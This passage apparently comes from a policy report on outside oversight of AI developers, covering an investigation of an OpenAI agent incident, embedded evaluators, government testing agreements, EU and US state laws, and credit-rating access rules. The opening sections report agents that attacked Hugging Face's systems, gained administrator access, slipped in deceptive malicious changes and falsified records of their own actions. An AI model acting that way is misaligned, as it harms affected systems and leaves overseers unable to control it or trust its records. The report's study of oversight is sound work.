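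METR had also proposed examining whether an incident fits a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour. The investigation covered none of this, nor how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how OpenAI planned to fix them. OpenAI also chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded a later compromise of its own infrastructure.

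Narrow questions made a six-day investigation feasible, but OpenAI was left to answer the more embarrassing questions itself. It published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's. In it, OpenAI says that it engaged CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, to validate key findings, and that the work by METR and Redwood informed its analysis. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, although a reader could easily take the mention of its work as an endorsement.

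### Who chose the records

The investigators used a copy of the message board and a set of transcripts, both supplied by OpenAI. Each transcript contained a single agent's actions and its raw chain of thought.

| Visit | What OpenAI supplied | How complete it was |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts and part of the message board, then about 200 more transcripts and the full 1.2 million board entries | Unknown |
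| 5–6 August | The same records, with explanations of how staff had selected them | The transcripts held roughly 30% of the agents' activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had | A little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board |

OpenAI's staff had assembled the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses, a method that mostly finds what the searcher already knows to look for. The investigators could test the selection because they also had the message board. They picked 100 messages at random and found that 15 concerned the attack. When they looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15, they found only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then ran a larger test that produced the 30% estimate.

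Accountants use the same method when they pick deliveries from a warehouse log and look for the matching invoices. The method lets assessors who did not choose the evidence estimate how much is missing, if they have a second record to compare it with.

METR had asked for a broader set of records on 3 August. It offered to continue without them if its report could describe the gap, and OpenAI accepted because collecting the data would take substantial time. But on 12 August OpenAI invited the investigators back to study a more complete set. This time they traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that produced them, and believed they had identified the agent behind six more.

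On the extra visit, the investigators discovered that agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this. OpenAI deserves credit for offering the third visit, but the terms don't seem to have required it to.

### What the investigators could not examine

The investigators could not query the model mainly responsible for the attack, an internal research prototype. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. Restricting access to a dangerous model is sensible, but it prevented the investigators from running experiments to see what else the model would do. They also had to request data from OpenAI because they could not search its systems themselves. OpenAI granted several requests and let them speak in some depth with nine researchers.

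The message board was weaker as evidence because agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

Most of the transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. It produced more than a thousand pages, with errors that took the investigators some time to catch. In one case, its description of an agent's attempt to slip malicious changes into a Hugging Face project did not make clear that the agent was being deceptive. METR found no case in which the model had lied, but warned that the investigators could have missed one. A rival company's model would have had less reason to protect OpenAI's agents, but using it would probably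 have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor.

As usual, METR accepted free model usage but no payment. The usage was worth about $400,000, and OpenAI raised METR's rate limit tenfold between the first and third visits.

### Who could edit the report

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR and Redwood could describe the scope and terms of the work in general, but it could redact any other nonpublic information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. They also repeated the redaction summary statement from METR's four-company report.

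Even with these cuts, the public learned more than it would have from OpenAI alone. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out that OpenAI's own report includes almost none of the models' reasoning verbatim. Without the outside report, readers would have had to accept OpenAI's description of why the agents acted as they did.

OpenAI's comments went beyond confidentiality. In response, the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR made the final decision on these changes. It acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its judgments, but it stood by its conclusions. Readers can't tell where the wording was softened, although they can see where a paraphrase replaced a quotation.

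A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted access and editorial independence like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. That is a fair standard for a serious incident, but METR was working by invitation, without the NTSB's legal powers.

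### Access in a hurry

The emergency helped METR in several ways. OpenAI gave it more than a thousand transcripts that OpenAI said were unredacted, and OpenAI's researchers made time to explain them while the events were fresh. METR published ten days after its last visit, much faster than with the four-company report. OpenAI had also announced the investigation before it knew the findings, so it could not have withdrawn unnoticed, whereas any of the four companies could have done so in the spring.

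The short notice also hampered the investigation. The first visit lasted about two days, and the investigators received the fullest records of the message board late on the last day. The transcripts did not show when each action took place, so the investigators estimated the times from clues such as an agent checking a clock. They ran twelve automated searches over the final set of transcripts but had too little time to make much use of the results from three of them.

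An agreement made before any incident could have settled how OpenAI would select records, whether it would keep a usable copy of the model in isolation, and how long the investigators could stay. The investigators would still have needed the right to make new requests, because the parties could not have predicted which records would matter. The investigators learned what to ask for by finding gaps in what they had.

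The larger drawback of investigating after an incident is that someone has to notice it first. An evaluator already inside the company might find the problem earlier.

### The promise of employee-level access

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer for an extended period. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i test sui suoi LLM a valutatori esterni*, they would have limited access to Anthropic's offices and tools and would publish without editorial control. Anthropic could not redact a conclusion merely for being unfavourable. Thezvi describes the promised access as broader, equivalent to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same.

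Anthropic has since put part of this into practice. In October it gave six METR researchers employee-level access and the right to publish some assessments without its approval. In November, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement printed by ETV Bharat that this work had begun well before the commitment and was separate from it. The report therefore does not show how the embedded arrangement works.

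OpenAI took longer to settle its terms. Constantin reported that it published four priorities for outside assessors in September, along with its seven principles. In October it was still finalising contracts, and on 16 November it named four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training.

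Goodfire fits the description of an independent assessor least well. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish findings. Thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal suggests some independence, but it is awkward for Goodfire to assess a possible buyer.

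### What OpenAI's assessors may see and say

OpenAI says it gives assessors some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and model checkpoints (copies saved during training), depending on what each assessment needs. This gives assessors far more access than ordinary users, but less than employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

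Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people. That helps an assessor who knows whom to ask for, but it does little for an engineer who wants to report a concern without his managers knowing he is the source. Mikita Balesni, who blames his dismissal from OpenAI on his contact with evaluators, wrote in a post quoted by CNBC that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whether or not he is right about the dismissal, that fear would make informal conversations less useful to an assessor.

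Apollo can also publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this an attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that one training run rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo cannot find it in the training records, Apollo may not repeat the claim. It may disclose that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, and a formal confirmation is stronger evidence than a casual remark. But readers could not tell a false rumour from a true one that OpenAI preferred not to confirm.

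Apollo Research insisted on being able to explain such limits. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to discuss the conditions of Apollo's work publicly as essential to the pilot. Apollo plans two reports, which will list the questions it could not assess.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has headings for scoping, on-site work, disputes, employee discussions, conflicts of interest and publication, but none for how OpenAI selects assessors or how others could apply. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a rule on when it may remove an evaluator. Such a rule matters more once a developer has given up its veto over reports, because it might still prevent an unfavourable one by ending the evaluator's access before the work is finished.

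By December 2026, these arrangements had produced signed agreements and some published terms, but apparently no assessment showing how the terms work in a dispute. If Apollo's team started when the pilot was announced, its four months will end in March 2027.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump presented technology executives with a voluntary accord that encourages AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". According to CNBC, it was still unclear in October who would pay the auditors and evaluators, what access they would have and to whom they would report. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem, "as always, is money", because evaluators need a viable way to support themselves.

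No one seems to have published terms of access under the accord since. Its wording also lets a company choose an evaluator instead of an auditor, and an evaluator might test one model without examining how the company is run. The accord is voluntary, although governments can require audits by law.

OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, which it describes as an agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls. Thezvi finds it plausible that the programme meets that commitment but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He points out that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord but not the promise. Without agreed terms, a company could claim to have honoured the accord whether it opened its training records to outsiders for four months or hired a consultant to test a released model for a week.

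## Governments: testing agreements and legal duties to disclose

The White House accord left companies free to choose their assessors and settle the terms. Governments can also obtain nonpublic information themselves. Britain and the US federal government mostly ask developers for it. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers to disclose it, although the New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027.

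### Testing by agreement in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute, part of Britain's science and technology ministry, tests advanced models before release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, does the same. Neither can legally require developers to submit a model, so both depend on agreements with them.

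NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when CAISI was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. According to MeriTalk, each company's memorandum of understanding gave the agency access to major new models before and after public release. In May 2026 CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and related research.

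NIST does not appear to have published the memoranda themselves, so outsiders know that CAISI may test xAI's next model. They don't know whether CAISI will receive a helpful-only variant, how long it will have to test the model, or whether xAI can object to publication of the results.

The British government has published memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These are broad statements of intent to work together, including on security research. They don't specify which version of a model the institute will receive or what it may publish about the model.

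Both institutes publish some results. In late 2024 they released joint reports on tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1, covering biology, hacking and software development. Under its published approach to evaluations, the UK institute releases selected results but withholds proprietary or security-sensitive material and the details of its methods. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 combined results from more than 30 models without naming most of them. The report showed that models were improving quickly at hacking, but did not identify which developer's safeguards were weakest.

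CAISI published a detailed evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It needed no agreement with DeepSeek because anyone can download the models' weights. A government tester has the most freedom to publish when it has no obligations to the developer, just as METR could freely publish whatever it learned from public access.

Governments may also pass information to each other. Anthropic gave the UK institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before the model's release in June 2024, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart under a partnership the two governments had signed that April. Sharing results avoids duplicate work and lets a second team question the first team's findings, but independent raters do not receive the shared results.

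### The White House's unpublished framework

An executive order of 2 June 2026 created another voluntary route for disclosure. A developer can work with the government to determine whether a new model is a "covered frontier model". Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that participating developers can then give government evaluators access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order requires measures to protect confidentiality and intellectual property and to guard against insiders who might leak or steal the model. It also states that it does not create a licensing or permit system.

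The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, according to Fortune (2026). The tests of hacking ability and the threshold for coverage are classified, though officials share the threshold with developers "as appropriate". The framework for carrying out the order is unclassified, but the White House chose not to release it. The Next Web reported that an official told reporters the government would not necessarily "broadcast" material just because it was unclassified. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). In August, officials went over the finished framework in staff-level meetings with invited companies. Uninvited companies and researchers outside the process had to rely on press reports.

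They could learn a little about the timing of tests from those reports. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials at the August meetings encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more relevant to what customers will use, but much of the company's internal use of the model would happen before the tests.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that this secrecy defeats the purpose of evaluation. In its view, the public needs a second opinion on a developer's safety claims, but that opinion is of little use if nobody knows who gave it, what they tested or whether they were competent. People may suspect that a company won approval through political connections, or that the government held back a model for equally bad reasons. Cato also asked whether a developer would remain liable for harm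 if its safety claims were false but the government had approved its model.

Security is a good reason to keep parts of the framework secret. A developer that knows the test questions can train its model on them, and one that knows the threshold can aim to stay just below it. Detailed results could show hackers which attacks a model is best at. Cato accepts that some details should stay classified, but argues that officials could withhold them without hiding the definition of a covered model or the evaluation criteria.

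Cato is right about most of the framework. Publishing the rules for becoming a trusted partner would not tell thieves where to look for unreleased models, though publishing the partners' names might. Disclosing how long evaluators keep a model and who settles disputes with its developer would not help anyone attack a power station.

Cato goes too far, though, in concluding that a framework that raises more questions than it answers is worse than none. If government testers find that a model can break into a widely used program, they may have 30 days to get the program fixed. The fix would protect people who never hear about the test, although it wouldn't give them a reason to trust the next model.

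Secrecy may also reduce the number of models officials get to test. Semafor reported industry concerns that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer because they knew too little about the framework.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union's AI Act applies to developers whether or not they consent. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules, mainly through its AI Office.

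Under Article 91, the Commission can request the technical documentation that developers must keep, and any further information it needs to judge whether they are complying. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline, and the fines for wrong or misleading answers. Before sending it, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about what information exists and what the office needs.

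If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can do its own evaluation of the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The Commission can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and the act requires it to adopt rules for selecting them.

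This route could give an appointed evaluator much stronger evidence than a voluntary agreement would. METR had to assume that OpenAI's checklist answers about GPT-5 were true. If the Commission sent OpenAI the same questions under Article 91, a false answer could lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission still had doubts, it could request access to the model and code to check the answers.

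The threat of a large fine gives a company a strong reason to ask all of its training teams before it answers a question, but it does not guarantee that the answer will be correct. Anthropic's first answer about the training of Claude Opus 4 was wrong, apparently by honest mistake, and a fine might only have made its lawyers draft the answer more cautiously.

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. It protects trade secrets and source code in particular, along with inspections and audits, public and national security, and legal proceedings. Authorities may request only what is strictly necessary, must protect it against hackers, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

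This duty covers any expert the Commission appoints under Article 92. She might read the training code of the most capable model in Europe and be unable to tell anyone outside the process what she found. The act does not require the Commission to publish her evaluation. Compulsory access therefore gives the assessor evidence but does not ensure that the public learns what it means.

### Outside evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice

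The public may learn more through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but if the developer of a model with systemic risk does not sign, it must show the Commission another adequate way to comply. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on outside evaluators, and Meta refused to sign.

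Signatories must test a model with systemic risk themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. Evaluators qualify if they have the relevant expertise, protect information properly, and agree to keep commercial secrets. Signatories must give them adequate access, time and resources. To help keep the tests secret, signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission.

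There are two exceptions. A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. It also doesn't need them if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. A signatory that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

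The second exception could be abused, because the signatory decides who is qualified. The signatory could describe the job so narrowly that only its usual testers fit, or so unattractively that nobody applies. But a public call leaves a record, so if five competent organisations answered it and the signatory reported finding none, the five could complain to the AI Office.

The code goes further for models already on the market. To help signatories monitor such a model, a suitable number of independent evaluators must receive free access to:

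- the most capable versions on the market
- the chains of thought of those versions, where they exist
- the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only variant, if there is one

Signatories must publish their criteria for judging applications for this access. They can set stricter criteria for the helpful-only variant than for the ordinary model, and can provide access on their own premises or hardware.

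The terms of publication are also unusually specific. A signatory may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find, as long as the evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. To keep this protection, evaluators must also follow the signatory's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure may not let the signatory delay publication by more than 30 business days, unless earlier release would materially increase the risk or there is a similarly exceptional reason.

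The excerpts from OpenAI's contracts, by contrast, set no deadline for OpenAI's approval and do not limit its grounds for refusing. Under the code, an evaluator who told a signatory on 1 March 2027 that its helpful-only variant gave good advice on growing a pathogen could normally publish by mid-April. That finding might well qualify for a longer delay, but a finding that the model flatters its users would not.

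These provisions come closer than any of the voluntary arrangements to letting assessors apply without an invitation. Their main weakness is that each signatory decides how many evaluators are suitable and which criteria to publish. The code also sets no deadline for answering an application. Evaluators get access only to the model, and only after release, so they would not learn how the developer trained it or why managers approved it.

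Some of the material goes only to the AI Office. Signatories must send the Office a report on each model, including the outside evaluators' reports where confidentiality agreements permit. They also publish a summary if one is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information from it.

### California: redactions with reasons

California took a lighter approach with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) applies mainly to "large frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

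These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A company could meet the last requirement by reporting that it had used none.

Companies may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

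This makes Anthropic's voluntary practice of labelling redactions a legal duty for such documents. If a company removes the number of hours its testers spent trying to get past a model's safeguards, it must say what kind of information it removed and why. It might write that it removed details of its testing to protect trade secrets. A reader then knows what the missing passage was about and can ask why those details would help a competitor. The law does not provide for an outsider to check the company's reason by reading the redacted and unredacted versions, as METR did with Anthropic's reports. California's attorney general can investigate, but would first need some cause for suspicion.

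A second channel under SB 53 is confidential from the start. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and give the office in writing. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

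These summaries cover the period that METR considers most important, when a company's staff are using a model that nobody outside the company can examine. But the state receives a summary the company wrote of its own assessment. An emergency office may not have anyone who can tell a sound argument about deceptive AI agents from a poor one, and the need-to-know rule probably prevents it from simply forwarding the summary to an evaluator that could.

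SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable. The prohibition is not limited to published statements, so it might cover a developer's confidential answers to an evaluator's checklist. That would give those answers more legal weight than a contract alone would. No court seems to have considered this question, and only the attorney general could bring a case.

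The law also helps assessors in two smaller ways. Sharing a model with an outside party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer can share an unreleased model without triggering the duty to publish. Developers must also give the public a way to contact them. An uninvited rater could use it to ask for nonpublic information, but the law does not require the developer to answer.

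An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The requirement would not have started until 2030, to give a young industry time to grow. Legislators removed it before the bill passed.

### New York: the same template without an audit

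New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law in December 2025, and legislators amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. As of December 2026, it had not taken effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing a core template of definitions, thresholds and duties.

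New York's RAISE Act does not require developers to give auditors access. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates pushed unsuccessfully for outside audits in both California and New York. New York instead relies on what developers publish and report to the state. Developers there have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days. Faster reporting helps officials respond to an emergency but gives outside assessors no evidence to examine.

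### Illinois: a compulsory audit from 2028

Illinois was the first state to require an audit. The governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as such, whichever is later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The auditor can be required to read them on the developer's premises and keep them confidential, and the developer can also forbid copying and restrict note-taking. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the audit's result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

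Suppose a developer promises in its published framework that testers will try a helpful-only variant of every new model before release. In 2028 an auditor asks for the test logs and approval records for the year's four models. She reads them in a locked room at the company's offices and finds that managers released one model without the test because they were in a hurry. She must describe this "material deviation" in her report, explain the reason and recommend how to prevent it from happening again. She must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the staff responsible for safety have enough authority.

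The auditor's report must describe her methods, the kind of information she reviewed, the personnel involved and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it. Readers would therefore learn what kind of evidence the auditor saw. METR's clients have only sometimes let it disclose this.

The company, not the auditor, publishes the report. It has 30 days to post a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions". The act allows redactions only on the same grounds as in California, and the company must likewise describe and justify them. In the example, the company could probably remove the names of the pathogens in the test, but it would struggle to find a lawful reason to remove the fact that it had skipped the test.

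The auditor can probably review redactions too, because she has the unredacted documents and must judge whether the company complied with the section of the act that permits only necessary redactions. The act would then require a kind of review that METR has done for Anthropic by invitation. But the company then redacts the auditor's own report, and the act gives her no express right to publish an objection. The confidentiality terms she accepted may prevent her from making one.

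The company sends the redacted report to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general, but DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted one. Yet the act exempts any unredacted audit reports held by these offices from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected that the offices might obtain some. The company must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, which preserves it for a possible court case.

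The auditor judges only whether the company complied with the act and followed its own framework. The act requires the framework to describe the company's approach to various risks but sets no minimum standard for most of them, so a company that promised very little and did it would pass. It is unclear whether "materials" includes the model itself, so an auditor who wanted to repeat a test might have to negotiate for access to it.

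Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have expertise in frontier safety. No such standards yet exist for a frontier developer's safety practices, so auditors may disagree about whether a company has "substantially complied".

The penalties are modest. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to commission an audit, and up to $3 million for each later one. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The embarrassment of being caught would probably matter more than the fine.

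Illinois, like California, also requires confidential summaries of internal-use risk assessments. From January 2027, large developers must give the state the names and contact details of three people, the first of whom must handle inquiries from government bodies. The state will publish a list of the developers but not the contacts, so a rater with questions about an unpublished test will still have to find the right person to ask.

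### California's verifiers and registry

California took up outside assessment again on 9 September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither law gives auditors a right to a developer's records, but both could help readers judge who is qualified to inspect those records.

Under SB 813, which takes effect in January 2027, California's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to take the required steps for selecting and regulating them. The legislature's summary, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), describes duties for the agency and for the organisations, which must report annually once designated, but mentions no duty for developers to hire one. The bill's author, Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary in a statement published by the California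 State Senate.

An early version of the bill would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. The summary of the final version doesn't include this presumption. Without it, companies don't get legal protection for passing a weak inspection, but a company with something to hide has little to lose by not seeking certification.

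AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer or conduct an audit covered by the act without registering, according to CalMatters, and the public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors. CIO Dive reports that the registry will have standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

These laws could make it harder for a developer to pass off an undemanding reviewer as a rigorous one. A reader could look up an unfamiliar auditor and see whether the state had registered or designated it. But in December 2026 the registry did not exist, and the agency had more than a year to decide how to designate verifiers.

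### The FRONTIER Act proposal

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would create licensed verification organisations to assess whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. This test is more demanding than the one an Illinois auditor must apply, because a company could follow its framework faithfully and still fail if the framework is bad.

In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) support the bill by citing the hacking incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. They say the public learned of these only because the companies chose to disclose them. They expect licensing to create a market for verification, which would draw experts out of the AI companies and give insurers a basis for pricing the risk. Freedman runs Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813, so he has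 a stake in this model of oversight.

Their argument supports independent verification better than it supports the claim that verification would have uncovered these incidents. Anthropic found its own incidents only when it searched old records after OpenAI's disclosure. A verifier that reviewed the company's safety framework once a year might also have missed them, unless it had access to the logs and thought to search them. Hugging Face's security team had also noticed the attack on its systems, so OpenAI was not the only possible source of information about it.

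The bill is only a proposal and gives no assessor any rights. According to DLA Piper, legislators are also considering independent audits in another federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Illinois has prepared for a federal law by allowing developers to comply with a designated federal standard instead of the state's if the federal standard includes audits at least as strict.

### Who gains access

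Under most of these arrangements, the developer gives information to a government or to an assessor that the developer or a government has chosen. The table shows each arrangement's status in December 2026 and what it offers a rater that nobody has hired.

| Arrangement and status | Who receives nonpublic information | Is disclosure compulsory? | Who may publish | What an unhired rater gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
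| UK institute and CAISI agreements; operating | The institutes, which may share with each other | No | The institutes publish selected results; the full terms are not public | Published results only |
| White House framework; completed, unpublished | Government evaluators, then "trusted partners" | No | Unknown | Nothing |
| EU AI Act; enforceable since August 2026 | The Commission and its appointed experts | Yes, on request | The Commission, within its confidentiality duty | Nothing directly |
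| EU Code of Practice; in use | Outside evaluators and the AI Office | Only for signatories | Evaluators of released models, normally after a delay of at most 30 business days | A chance to apply for model access under published criteria |
| California SB 53; in force | The Office of Emergency Services | Yes | The developer, with justified redactions | Public documents, reasons for redactions and a way to contact the developer |
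| New York RAISE Act; effective January 2027 | The state | Yes | Mainly the developer | Public documents |
| Illinois SB 315; effective January 2027, audits from 2028 | The hired auditor; the state receives summaries and a redacted audit report | Yes | The developer, with justified redactions | The redacted audit report, but no access to the evidence |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405; signed, not yet operating | Verifiers and auditors, if a developer engages them | Not under these laws | Verifiers report to the agency and legislature | A possible route to official recognition, but no right to information |
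| FRONTIER Act; proposed | Licensed verifiers | Undecided until enacted | Undecided until enacted | Nothing at present |

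## Credit rating agencies: confidential access under published rules

Most laws and agreements on AI give unhired raters no access to private evidence. In American finance, some unhired raters have been able to get such evidence since 2010. Rule 17g-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lets credit rating agencies read the confidential file on certain bonds even when the seller has hired a competitor. Published rules state which agencies qualify for access and what they must promise in return.

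The rule opened the files, but unhired agencies seem to have published few ratings based on them.

### A rating that rivals could not check

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay. When a carmaker issues an ordinary bond, any agency can study the company's published accounts and grade the bond without an invitation. Structured finance products are much harder to grade this way. A bank might pool 5,000 mortgages and sell bonds that pay investors out of the homeowners' monthly payments. The risk depends on the details of the loans and the contract that sets which investors lose money first if homeowners default. Before the rule, the bank or other firm behind the deal (the arranger) could give this information only to the agency it was paying for a rating.

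That agency had a reason to rate generously because the issuer was paying it. As the SEC (2025) explains, an agency paid by issuers may give higher ratings than it should in order to keep them as clients. An issuer can also approach several agencies in search of the highest rating, a practice called rating shopping. Rival agencies might suspect that a rating was too high but could not prove it without the loan data. Raters that compile AI safety scorecards from public documents are in much the same position as those rivals.

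According to the SEC, its original proposal was meant to let others, including academics, analyse a security while the hired agency was still rating it. The version it adopted in *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2009) opened the files only to agencies registered with the SEC.

### How a rival gets the file

The rule puts the legal duty on the hired agency. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), an agency may not rate a structured product for an arranger that pays it unless the following steps are in place:

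1. The hired agency keeps a list, on a password-protected website, of all such products for which it is preparing a first rating. Each entry gives the type of security, the issuer's name, the date work began and the address of a second website that holds the file.
2. The arranger promises in writing to post on that second website everything it gives the hired agency for the rating, at the same time as it gives it.
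3. Another registered agency signs a certification for the calendar year, files it with the SEC and sends copies to the hired agency and the arranger. Both must then let it in.

The hired agency must provide its list free of charge. Neither it nor the arranger may turn away a rival that meets the conditions, even if that rival's past ratings were harsh. Every agency signs the same text, so nobody has to negotiate an NDA.

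After the sale, the arranger must also post whatever it gives the hired agency for monitoring the rating, such as figures on how many borrowers have stopped paying. The website must show which information is current. AI evaluators have a similar need, as METR found with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

The rule has two notable gaps. A rival sees only what the arranger gave the hired agency, so the file will contain little if that agency asked few questions. The rule also does not require the arranger to answer a rival's own questions. An exemption also applies to a foreign issuer if the hired agency reasonably concludes that all sales will take place outside the United States.

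At the end of 2024 ten agencies were registered, six of them for asset-backed securities, according to the SEC. To register, an agency must have adequate money and managers and must be able to comply with the rules on confidential information and conflicts of interest. The SEC examines every agency at least once a year and can punish one for mishandling confidential information, but the law forbids it to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them.

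### The promises in the certification

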